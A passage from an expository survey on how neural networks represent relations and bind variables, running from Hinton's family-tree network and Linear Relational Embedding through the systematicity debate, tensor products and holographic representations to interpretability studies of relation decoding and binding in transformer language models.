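A program can match a triple with a blank in any position, but Hinton's network could only fill in the last position. The network also used separate units and learned separate patterns for Colin as the person in the question and Colin as the answer, because this version left out the translation mechanism from 1981. Learning that Colin's father is James therefore did not automatically record that James's son is Colin. Hinton did not present back-propagation as a theory of how the brain learns, because it uses connections in reverse, which the brain is not known to do.

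### Relations as matrices

In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton reported in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many triples were missing from the data, and that such networks typically made one or two errors even when only four cases were held out. Their alternative, Linear Relational Embedding, represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, a table of numbers that transforms one vector into another. Applying the matrix for "father" to Colin's vector should give a vector close to James's.

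Paccanaro and Hinton illustrated the idea with clock-like arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 9, where 9 + 3 gives 2. One solution places the ten numbers around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and treats addition as rotation. The number 4 is at 144 degrees, and adding 3 rotates it by 108 degrees to 252, the position of 7. The same rotation matrix adds 3 to any of the numbers. The program found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible facts and answered the other 20 correctly.

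It can't learn such an arrangement just by bringing each result close to the right answer, since it could do that perfectly by making every vector zero. It must also keep the result away from wrong answers. For a first concept **a**, a relation *R* and a correct answer **b**, training therefore maximises

P(**b**) = e^(−‖*R***a** − **b**‖²) / Σ e^(−‖*R***a** − **v**‖²),

where the sum covers the vectors **v** of all the concepts. The probability is high only if *R***a** is much closer to **b** than to any other concept.

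Vectors of three numbers were enough to store all 112 triples in the family trees. The program also generalised perfectly when Paccanaro and Hinton withheld 12 triples, even when these included both facts about Colin's aunts. It had to learn what "aunt" means from other people's aunts, and to learn Colin's place in the tree from his other relatives. Paccanaro and Hinton then tried a real family of 49 people over five generations, with 644 triples, and found that errors increased slowly as they withheld more of the data.

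Most of the program's errors on family trees came from treating "brother" as "son of one's parents", which makes a man his own brother. A symbolic rule can exclude this by requiring the two people to be different, but a matrix has no variables to compare. Paccanaro and Hinton attributed the errors to the lack of an explicit mechanism for binding variables. Other researchers tried to provide one with methods such as tensor products.

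Paccanaro's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts from Relational Data* compares Linear Relational Embedding with FOIL, a program that learns symbolic rules from examples. A rule that defines "uncle" through other relations applies immediately to any family, whereas Linear Relational Embedding has to learn a vector for each new person. But FOIL can define a relation only if the other relations contain the necessary information. It can't define "mother" from "parent", "child" and "spouse", because none of them indicates anyone's sex. Linear Relational Embedding can still learn "mother" from examples.

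The linear method also needed fewer facts. Paccanaro trained the vectors and matrices on 88 of the 112 triples, then used 12 more, along with 12 questions that have no answer, to set a threshold for answering "don't know". The program then responded correctly to all 288 combinations of a person and a relation, including those with no answer. FOIL had got 78 of 80 cases right in tests that each held out four. A linear method can represent any set of two-place relations if the vectors are long enough, but only some relations among three or more things. Paccanaro removed this restriction by adding a layer of non-linear units.

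### Rumelhart's network of living things

David Rumelhart applied Hinton's approach to a hierarchy like the one Collins and Quillian had tested. His network had input units for eight living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). Given "canary" and "can", it had to switch on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The network formed a pattern for each living thing in a set of eight units between the input and the output.

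After training, the canary's pattern resembled the robin's most, the fishes' less and the plants' least. The network had reproduced the hierarchy as degrees of similarity, without any links from "canary" to "bird" or from "bird" to "animal". To test whether a new concept would inherit properties, Rumelhart added a sparrow and trained only its connections to the pattern units, using the fact that it is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The network then activated the properties of growing, moving, flying and having skin, wings and feathers for the sparrow, and partly activated properties that only some birds have, such as singing.

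Timothy Rogers and James McClelland used the network to model how children learn concepts. At first, its patterns for the eight species were nearly the same. The network then separated plants from animals, later birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Many studies have found that children also learn general distinctions before specific ones, though researchers dispute how general the earliest distinctions are.

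According to Rogers and McClelland, the network learned a property sooner if it tended to occur with other properties. The network learned that a canary has wings well before it learned that a canary is yellow, although it practised both facts equally often and more of the other living things were yellow than had wings. Wings come with feathers and flight, so learning about one of these properties helps the network learn the others. The three yellow things (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) have little else in common. The same process caused temporary mistakes. Partway through training, the network attributed leaves to the pine because other plants had them.

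To imitate brain damage, Rogers and McClelland added increasing amounts of random noise to the patterns. The network lost specific facts first, such as that a canary can sing, and kept general ones longest, such as that it can grow. It also began to attribute leaves to the pine again.

People with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of concepts, show the same pattern. In September 1991, one patient, JL, could still name pictures of a chicken, a duck and a swan. Six months later he called the duck and the swan "bird", and after another year he called them "dog" and "animal". Another patient copied a drawing of a swan from memory and gave it four legs.

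A hierarchy with cognitive economy has trouble explaining why patients lose specific facts before general ones. If damage breaks the link between "canary" and "bird", the patient should still know that canaries sing, a fact stored with "canary", but should no longer be able to work out that they have skin. Elizabeth Warrington had used the hierarchy to describe the disease in 1975, by assuming that knowledge disappears from the bottom up. That matches the symptoms, but it requires a way to reach general facts without passing through the damaged level. In Rumelhart's network, the canary's own pattern gives direct access to both specific and general facts, which also avoids the prediction about verification times that had been a problem for Collins and Quillian.

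The similarity between the network and the patients is informative because Rogers and McClelland used one mechanism for both learning and loss. But it depends on the training data more than it appears to, because the data came from a ready-made hierarchy whose properties already grouped the eight living things neatly. The network still learned the broad distinctions first when it trained without category names, using only appearance, parts and behaviour.

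### Why stronger patterns come first

Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived this order mathematically in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). They analysed a simpler network with one middle layer, in which each unit's activity is just the weighted sum of its inputs. Its training data can be as simple as this table, where 1 means that an item has a property:

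| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits such a table into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern separately. The amount *a* that it has learned by time *t* follows an S-shaped curve:

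*a*(*t*) = *s* / (1 + (*s*/*a*₀ − 1) × e^(−2*st*/τ))

Here *a*₀ is the small amount present at the start, and τ sets the overall speed of learning. Solving for the time at which the network has learned half of a pattern gives

*t* = (τ / 2*s*) × ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1).

With *a*₀ = 0.01, the patterns in the table above have these strengths and times:

| Pattern | Strength *s* | Half learned at |
|---|---:|---:|
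| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.05 τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.49 τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 2.30 τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 2.30 τ |

The contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the contrast between canary and salmon because it involves all four items rather than two. A network that has fully learned the shared pattern and the contrast between animals and plants, but nothing finer, gives "can fly" a value of 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. This is the same kind of mistake as assigning leaves to the pine.

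The stages depend on the middle layer. A network that connects items directly to properties reaches the halfway point in learning every pattern at about the same time. With a middle layer, each of the two sets of weights learns faster as the other grows, so learning speeds up for a strong pattern before a weak one. The theory is exact only for this simplified network, but it lets researchers calculate a prediction from the data instead of only describing one simulation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) cites the theory and attributes a similar hierarchy in language models to which words appear together.

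### The cost of adding one fact

These networks gained the ability to learn from examples and represent degrees of similarity, but they could no longer add a single fact at once. A semantic network can store a new fact about a canary by adding a few links without changing the existing ones, whereas a distributed network stores many facts in the same weights, so changing them for one fact affects the others.

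Two facts and two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose a robin has the input pattern (1, 0), a canary has the overlapping pattern (0.8, 0.6), and a single output unit should be 1 for red birds and 0 for others:

1. The network learns that the robin is red, which gives it the weights (1, 0). Its output for the canary is then 0.8, a reasonable guess based on similarity.
2. It learns only that the canary is not red. The usual correction changes the weights to (0.36, −0.48), and the output for the canary becomes 0.
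3. Its output for the robin has now fallen from 1 to 0.36.

The weights (1, −1.33) would store both facts, and the network can approach them by training on the two birds alternately. It takes eleven rounds before a correction for the canary leaves the output for the robin within 1% of the right value. With the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network could have stored each fact in a single step, but nothing it learned about the robin would have carried over to the canary. The overlap between patterns causes both the generalisation and the interference. Hinton acknowledged this drawback in 1989, writing that a network using such a procedure has to sweep through the whole set of associations many times to store one new one.

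The same year, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe the effect could be. They trained a network on the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, such as 1 + 6, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2. It learned these, but its answers to the earlier sums deteriorated almost immediately. At first, the new training disrupted even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

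McCloskey and Cohen also simulated an experiment in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with different second words. People still recalled about half of the first list after learning the second, but the network lost practically all of it. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. People forget less abruptly and less completely, so human memory evidently has some protection that the network lacked.

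In 1995, McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two complementary learning systems. The slow system, in the neocortex (the brain's outer layer), extracts what many experiences have in common and works like Rumelhart's network. The fast system, in and around the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, stores individual experiences as patterns that overlap little. It reactivates these experiences from time to time so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed in with existing knowledge.

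An experiment that taught Rumelhart's network about penguins, which are birds but swim instead of flying, illustrated the need to mix new facts with old ones during training. When the network trained on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but made errors about other animals. When the penguin facts alternated with the old ones, it learned more slowly but with very little interference.

Evidence from patients supports the division. People with extensive damage around the hippocampus have great difficulty learning new facts and lose many recent ones, but keep their general knowledge. People with semantic dementia can often learn new things quickly even as they lose their general knowledge. Researchers disagree more about whether damage around the hippocampus spares very old memories of particular events.

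New facts are less disruptive if they fit what a network has already learned. Paccanaro trained Linear Relational Embedding on the family of 49 people without any of the 14 triples that mentioned his father. He then added one of them, that Alberto's father is Pietro. After 80 more training iterations, the program answered correctly for all 644 triples, including the 13 still left out of training. A semantic network would have stored the new triple immediately but would have needed rules about families to infer the other 13. The program learned those regularities from data, but it had to keep training on the old facts to add the new one.

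## Rules and roles in distributed networks

The networks that learned family trees and living things answered questions by completing patterns rather than applying one rule after another, as a person does when working through DONALD + GERALD. Hinton and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 1986 that it would be "wrong to view distributed representations as an alternative" to semantic networks or production systems. They expected distributed patterns to give such schemes abilities that a theorist could then take for granted, such as finding a memory from a partly wrong description or choosing the best rule when none fits exactly.

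Rules are a hard test of this view because the same variable may appear twice in a rule, which then applies only if both occurrences have the same value. Matching such a rule takes more than comparing patterns. *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988) describes a network called DCPS that can match rules of this kind.

### Storing triples in 2,000 units

The working memory of DCPS holds triples of symbols, much as Soar's does. The symbols are the 25 letters from A to Y, which gives 25³ = 15,625 possible triples. Usually only about half a dozen are present at once, so a memory with one unit per triple would leave nearly all its units inactive. DCPS uses 2,000 units instead.

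Each unit has a random table with six letters for each position. One unit, for example, accepts C, F, M, Q, S or W in first place, A, E, H, K, T or Y in second, and B, D, J, M, P or R in third. It therefore responds to 6³ = 216 triples, including (F, A, B) and (C, K, R). Since every unit covers 216 of the 15,625 triples, the average number of units for any one triple is

2,000 × 6³ / 25³ = 27.6, or about 28.

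The network stores a triple by switching on all the units that represent it. Each unit helps represent 216 triples, but two unrelated triples share less than one unit on average. With (F, A, B) and (F, C, D) in memory, 55 units are on. These include all the units for both stored triples, but not much more than 40% of the units for any other triple. Touretzky and Hinton count a triple as present if at least 75% of its units are on.

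This memory has no fixed number of slots. As it fills up, more of the units for triples that were never stored become active. It can hold about 20 random triples before one of these false triples has 75% of its units active. If the stored triples share their first two letters, as (F, A, A) and (F, A, B) do, it can hold only four, and a fifth raises the most active false triple to 86%. With 25 triples that have no letters in common, the most active false triple reaches only 70%.

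Deleting a triple switches its units off, which also weakens similar triples. After two very similar triples are deleted, a stored triple keeps only 64% of its units and no longer counts as present. After 24 random deletions, it still has 76% of them. Storing the triple again restores it.

Touretzky and Hinton took the limits of human short-term memory as a sign that this memory may also use distributed patterns. The limits alone are weak evidence, because Newell's PSG produced a similar limit with a short list. A better test would be whether people confuse similar items as the network does.

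### Matching a rule and binding a variable

Every rule in the main version of DCPS has two conditions and one variable. A typical rule, with the variable *x*, is:

- **If** (*x*, A, B) and (*x*, C, D) are in working memory,
- **then** add (G, *x*, P) and delete (*x*, R, *x*).

If working memory contains (F, A, B) and (F, C, D), the network has to select this rule, bind *x* to F, add (G, F, P) and delete (F, R, F). It uses four further groups of units:

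- **Two condition groups**, each with 2,000 units that correspond to those of working memory. The units in a group inhibit one another, so only about 28 can stay on, which is enough for one triple.
- **A rule group**, with 40 units for each rule. Units for the same rule support one another and suppress the rest.
- **A binding group** of 333 units. Each unit votes for three letters, so each letter has about 40 votes. The units that vote for F support triples beginning with F in both condition groups, which forces the two conditions to agree on *x*.

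All these groups influence one another at the same time. Touretzky and Hinton measure how badly their states conflict by an energy,

*E* = Σ *θᵢsᵢ* − Σ *wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ*,

where *sᵢ* is 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, *θᵢ* is its threshold, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between two units. The second sum counts each pair once. They chose the weights so that a correct match has the lowest energy.

A network that only ever lowers its energy can get stuck in a near match, so DCPS adds chance. A unit whose input exceeds its threshold by *g* switches on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)), where *T* is called the temperature. For *g* = 33, the probability is 53% at a temperature of 300, 73% at 33, and practically 100% at 0.1. A match then proceeds as follows:

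1. At a temperature of 300, many units that could belong to a match switch on.
2. At 33, rules, letters and triples gain and lose support until one combination dominates.
3. At 0.1, only units with enough support stay on.
4. The network raises the thresholds. A correct match survives this. A partial match, such as (F, A, B) with (G, C, D), collapses because the binding group can't fully support both F and G.
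5. Connections from the rule units to working memory open briefly, and the binding units select the ones for F.

### What DCPS could do

DCPS ran a loop of six rules overnight, applying rules more than 1,000 times without an error. Its largest rule set had 17 rules. Matching one rule took about 90 seconds on a computer that had to simulate the parallel network step by step, whereas R1, which had far more rules, took a fraction of a second per cycle.

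The hardest cases had many near matches. In one example, six triples formed 36 possible pairs, of which one was correct and four were close. In another, four rules that could not apply shared their first condition, and together they pulled the network towards the wrong triple.

DCPS searches many rules and values in parallel, but it can bind only one rule at a time. It represents a value as belonging to a rule by having both active at once, so if two rules and two values were active, nothing would indicate which value went with which rule. The same problem arises with two people and two places in a common pool of units. Touretzky and Hinton connect this limit to Newell's suggestion that variable binding may be one reason why people think in sequence.

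Touretzky and Hinton argued that their Distributed Connectionist Production System (DCPS) refutes any strong claim that distributed networks cannot process symbols. They acknowledged that critics could still call it a very simple production system built in a peculiarly inefficient way.

### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made that kind of criticism general in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their main argument has three premises:

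1. **Thought is systematic.** Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. **Symbol structures explain this.** The two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, and mental processes respond to those positions.
3. **Networks face a dilemma.** If a network lacks such structures, it leaves systematicity unexplained. If it has them, it merely implements a symbol system.

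They concluded that connectionism may describe how the brain carries out symbolic thought, but is not a rival theory of thought.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, and were prepared to bet that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

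They also criticised Hinton's use of different patterns for the same person in different roles. If "John as lover" and "John as loved" are unrelated features, nothing explains why a mind that has one should have the other. The criticism fits Hinton's 1986 family-tree network, which had to learn about Colin separately in each of two roles. It applies less to his 1981 proposal, which linked a concept's patterns in different roles.

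### Where the argument is open to attack

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1993) objected to the first half of the dilemma. In his reconstruction, the argument starts from a network with one unit for each concept, which would represent "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" identically. Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the conclusion to distributed networks in a few sentences. But if the conclusion held for every network, it would also hold for networks that implement symbol systems, and Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that those can handle structure. The extension must therefore fail for some distributed networks, and they do not show that it fails only for the ones that implement symbol systems. This is a sound objection to the proof, though it does not by itself explain why thought is systematic.

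Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept all three premises in substance and agree that connectionism is a theory of implementation. They reject the further assumption that psychologists can explain thought without considering how the brain implements it, because the brain's hardware rules out some theories of the mind. For example, one could add two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding it to the first. Adding a million to a million this way would take a million steps, but people do it in under a second, and neurons are too slow to perform more than perhaps a hundred steps in sequence in that time.

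Chater and Oaksford's other example is everyday inference. If Fred walks past the window at nine, he is probably going to buy his newspaper, unless it is Christmas Day, someone is mugging him, or he is already reading the paper. A purely symbolic system needs a rule for each exception or a general description that covers them all. Chater and Oaksford thought that networks could make such flexible inferences from the similarity between patterns. This is a strong objection to the word "merely" in "merely implements", but it does not remove the need for structured representations.

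The second premise is also too strong, because symbols alone do not make a system systematic. DCPS has symbolic rules, but the variable must come first in both conditions. A rule can therefore match whoever loves the girl, (*x*, loves, girl), but not whomever the girl loves, (girl, loves, *x*). A symbol system is systematic only if its processes treat the positions alike, and its designer has to ensure that they do. David Touretzky and Bruce Krulwich later allowed the variable in any position, but this introduced a new kind of binding error.

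### Binding with tensor products

Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with a network that had structured representations but did not process them like a symbol system. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he binds a filler, such as the doctor, to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's. The table of products is called a tensor product.

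Take the earlier codes for the doctor, (1, 1, 1, 0), and the lawyer, (1, 1, 0, 1). Let the role of the one who hates be (1, 1) and the role of the one hated be (1, −1). Eight units can then store "the doctor hates the lawyer":

| | First four units | Last four units |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor as the one who hates | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Lawyer as the one hated | 1, 1, 0, 1 | −1, −1, 0, −1 |
| Sum | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 |

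The network identifies who hates by multiplying the two halves of the sum by that role's numbers, 1 and 1, and adding the results. This gives (2, 2, 2, 0), twice the pattern for the doctor. The other role's numbers, 1 and −1, give (2, 2, 0, 2), twice the pattern for the lawyer. The sum for "The lawyer hates the doctor" has the halves (2, 2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, −1, 1), so the same eight units distinguish the two sentences.

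Recovery is simple here because the two role patterns are at right angles. If they overlap, looking up a filler with its role's own pattern returns a mixture of fillers. For example, if the roles have equal length and a cosine of 0.6 between them, a search for the doctor returns the doctor plus 0.6 times the lawyer. The network can still recover the filler exactly with a corrected pattern, provided that no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. This requires each role pattern to contain at least as many numbers as there are roles. With more roles than that, recovery gets gradually worse instead of failing all at once.

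Many earlier schemes are special cases of the tensor product. If each role has a single unit of its own, the tensor product reduces to a separate group of units for each role. Smolensky also derives the triples in DCPS from a product of three patterns. With 2,000 units in each pattern, the full product would need 2,000³ = 8 billion units, of which DCPS keeps 2,000.

Tensor products show that distributed patterns can record who did what to whom. They also use the same pattern for John in every role, so a network that can represent John as the lover can also represent him as the loved. Whether this is more than an implementation of a symbolic system depends on how the network processes the patterns. Smolensky wanted networks to work on the whole pattern at once, weighing many constraints, and thought that a symbolic program merely implemented in a network would be as brittle as before.

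Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, replied that Smolensky's solution still did not work because his vectors encode the tree structures of the classical theory. This objection is strong if the trees alone explain the network's behavior, but it would lose its force if the network's parallel processing predicted errors or response times that the trees do not. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on particular models, not on the tensor product itself. According to a blog post on the dispute, *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky recalled that the exchange ended without either side persuading the other.

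### Trading size for noise

Tensor products grow quickly when one structure contains another. In "Sue thinks that the doctor hates the lawyer", the doctor has a role in the inner sentence, and the inner sentence has a role in the outer one, so the network has to multiply the vector for the doctor by two role vectors. If a filler vector has 100 numbers and a role vector has 10, one level of structure needs 1,000 numbers, two levels need 10,000, and four levels need 1,000,000.

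Tony Plate found a way to keep the size constant. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds vectors by circular convolution, which adds up the products in groups:

*zⱼ* = Σ *xₖyⱼ₋ₖ*

The sum runs over all positions *k*, and the index *j* − *k* wraps around at the ends. The tensor product of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) has nine numbers, which convolution combines into three. The first is 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 5 = 31, and the others are 31 and 28. Since the result is as long as the original vectors, it can fill a role in a larger structure.

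The compression loses information, so decoding a role returns its filler plus noise. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, a separate store of all the known items that returns the one closest to the noisy result.

For random vectors of length 1, the noise depends on how many numbers a vector has and how many pairs it holds. If one vector of *n* numbers holds *k* pairs, the right filler scores about 1 when the clean-up memory compares it with the decoded vector. A wrong item scores around 0, with a typical deviation of about √((*k* + 1)/*n*). With 500 numbers and three pairs, the deviation is 0.09, and mistakes are very unlikely. With 50 pairs, it is 0.32, and the best of a thousand wrong items also scores about 1, so the clean-up memory will often return a wrong item.

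Holographic vectors also allow quick comparisons between whole structures. In *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate used them to look for analogies, a task that requires a program to compare one situation with many stored ones. Holographic Declarative Memory applies the same approach to long-term memory and reproduced much of the fan effect.

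### Why the hybrids did not spread

DCPS required a great deal of work from its designers because it learned neither its weights nor its rules. The designers gave connections between rule and condition units a weight of 5, and those between binding and condition units a weight of 7, so that rules and variables would have about equal influence. They estimated such values by calculation, then adjusted them through experiments.

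It also made little use of the abilities that Hinton and colleagues had hoped for in 1986. The network could find a best partial match, but its last step discarded partial matches. It did not use similarity between triples to generalise, and similarity between rules was a problem because two rules with nearly the same conditions may have opposite effects, one adding a triple and the other deleting it. If such rules shared most of their units, those units would push working memory towards both adding and deleting the triple, so Touretzky and Hinton gave each rule its own 40 units.

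Tensor products were more general, but a designer still had to decide which roles a structure has. Smolensky had a procedure for learning good role patterns, but he did not think the learning methods and simulators of 1990 were powerful enough for a network to discover by itself how to represent sentences.

Chater and Oaksford considered the ability to learn the most persuasive attraction of networks, but these hybrids largely lacked it. Programmers who needed exact rules could run OPS5 on an ordinary computer, with far more rules and no blurring, and researchers who wanted a system that learned from examples could use back-propagation without specifying roles.

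Some networks of the period did learn to represent structure. Jordan Pollack's network learned to compress trees into patterns of fixed size, and Jeffrey Elman's processed sentences word by word and formed different patterns for "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary". Chalmers reported experiments in which a network applied operations that depend on sentence structure to such patterns without first extracting the parts. This was a better answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn than DCPS was, because the network did not imitate the steps of a symbolic program.

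Researchers still disagree about whether learning can produce the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, and argued that it matched human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that this network struggles with rules even slightly different from those in its training. This is evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim, but the network is small, so we can infer little from it about how language models, which are much larger, handle relations. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever, and that people are also imperfect at applying rules to new combinations.

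## Relations in today's neural networks

DCPS and tensor-product networks required their designers to choose the rules or roles in advance. Researchers have since tried three other approaches to relations in neural systems. Some build comparisons between objects into the network's design and let training determine what to compare. Others train a general-purpose network and then examine it for relations it has learned. A third group stores relations in a separate graph and retrieves them as needed.

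### Building comparisons into the network

In 2017, Adam Santoro and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced the relation network, which compares every pair of objects in a scene:

output = *f*(Σ *g*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ))

Here *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are vectors for two objects or two patches of an image. The small network *g* compares them, and a second network *f* turns the sum of all the comparisons into an answer. On CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple solid shapes, the relation network answered 95.5% correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 64 patches make 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs.

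Graph networks compare only the objects that a graph connects. They resemble semantic networks, but with learned vectors in place of the labels on nodes and links. In each round, the program updates every link from the two nodes it joins, then every node from its links. Peter Battaglia and colleagues set out the general design in 2018 and argued against having to choose between hand-built structure and learning from data. GraphCast, a weather model of this kind, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures in 2023.

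Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2020), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, went further towards symbols. They took their inspiration from symbolic AI, whose propositions are easy to reuse but usually have to be written by hand. Relation networks learn from data, but they smear objects and relations across one vector. PrediNet, their alternative, learns propositions from images:

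1. Each of 32 parallel units, called heads, picks out two objects in the image.
2. The network measures both objects on the same 16 learned scales.
3. It subtracts one set of measurements from the other. Each difference amounts to a proposition that the two objects are so far apart on that scale.
4. It adds the two coordinates of each object, which makes 20 numbers per head and 640 in all.

A small output network then learned to judge whether a relation held among shapes on a three-by-three grid. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for shapes and colours that never appeared in training:

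| Relation | Relation network | Attention network | Plain two-layer network | PrediNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two objects are the same | 73.2 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 100 |
| The top object also occurs in the bottom row | 61.6 | 88.4 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| It occurs there, and the other two objects differ | 55.0 | 54.7 | 84.4 | 95.4 |

PrediNet transferred what it had learned better than the networks it was compared with. After training on patterns in columns, it reached 85% accuracy on patterns in rows with all but its output network frozen, while the others stayed at chance (50%). The evidence is narrow, though, because the same team designed both the network and the puzzles.

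Shanahan and colleagues also had a small PrediNet output 64 propositions in the logic language Prolog and ran a query on them, but they had no intuitive understanding of the relations it had learned. Woods's question about what a link means therefore applies to learned links too, even when they are written as logical propositions.

The transformer, rather than relation networks or PrediNet, became the standard design for language and images. It also compares items in pairs but has no parts reserved for objects or relations. Graph networks remain useful where people know in advance which things are connected, such as the atoms in a molecule or neighbouring points on a weather map.

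### Reading facts out of long-term memory

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In each layer, it updates these vectors: attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other units transform each vector separately. The connection weights hold what the model learned in training and serve as long-term memory. The vectors it computes for the current text are closer to working memory.

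Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, examined how facts come out of the long-term store. For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", let **s** be the vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and **o** the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". They tested whether one formula could take the model from **s** to **o** for every musician:

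**o** ≈ β*W***s** + **b**

The matrix *W* describes how small changes in **s** affect **o**, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector **b** is a constant, and the number β corrects for *W*'s tendency to underestimate the changes. This formula is Paccanaro and Hinton's Linear Relational Embedding with a constant added. Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors and matrices to fit such a scheme, but the language model GPT-J was not designed to use one.

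Hernandez and colleagues scored the formula by how often it gave the same next token as GPT-J for new subjects, counting only facts GPT-J got right. For almost half of the 47 relations they tried, the formula agreed with GPT-J more than 60% of the time. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name 69 of the executives.

The formula's agreement with the model's answers doesn't by itself show that the model uses this information. The researchers therefore ran the formula backwards to find the change in **s** that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and put the altered vector into the model. For almost all relations, such edits succeeded more often than the formula had matched the model's answers.

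The formula could also recover facts missing from the model's output. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and let it complete the sentence a third time. The true answer was the model's first choice in only 2% of cases. Applying the relation's formula to the subject's vector (in this example, the formula for capitals to the vector for "England") put the true answer first in 54% of cases.

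Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same uneven results in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation, by giving the model neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and measuring how highly a linear readout of the vector for "France" ranked "Paris". Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the formula's success at 0.74.

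A linear map thus seems to work mainly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. When OLMo generated open-ended text about a city, the country appeared in 96% of cases, but when it generated text about a person, the father's name appeared in only 11%. In a semantic network, by contrast, a "father" link leads to the father no matter how obscure he is.

Some of the high scores also mean less than they seem to. The test checks only the first token of an answer, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer to where they studied was "University". Rohweder and colleagues also chose the formula's settings using the same subjects they scored it on, which favours the formula.

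### Keeping track of who has what

A text can contain facts that were not in a model's training data, such as where two invented people live. The model has to represent who lives where in its vectors for that text, which raises the binding problem again. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that language models solve this by adding matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors. If a text puts the doctor in the bank and the lawyer in the park, the model adds one pair of tags to "doctor" and "bank" and another to "lawyer" and "park". To answer where the doctor is, the model looks for the place whose tag matches the doctor's.

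Addition is enough here because every word keeps its own vector. Smolensky had to multiply fillers by roles because he stored a whole sentence in one set of units.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on texts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags in the model LLaMA-30B. If the tags do the binding, swapping them on the countries alone, or on the people alone, should exchange the answers, and swapping both should restore them. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

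| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The tags also carried over between tasks. With three people, where chance is 33%, the model got 88% right using tags from the capitals task itself, 71% using tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% using tags from a set of biographies. The tags appeared only in large enough models. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model bound entities in a different way.

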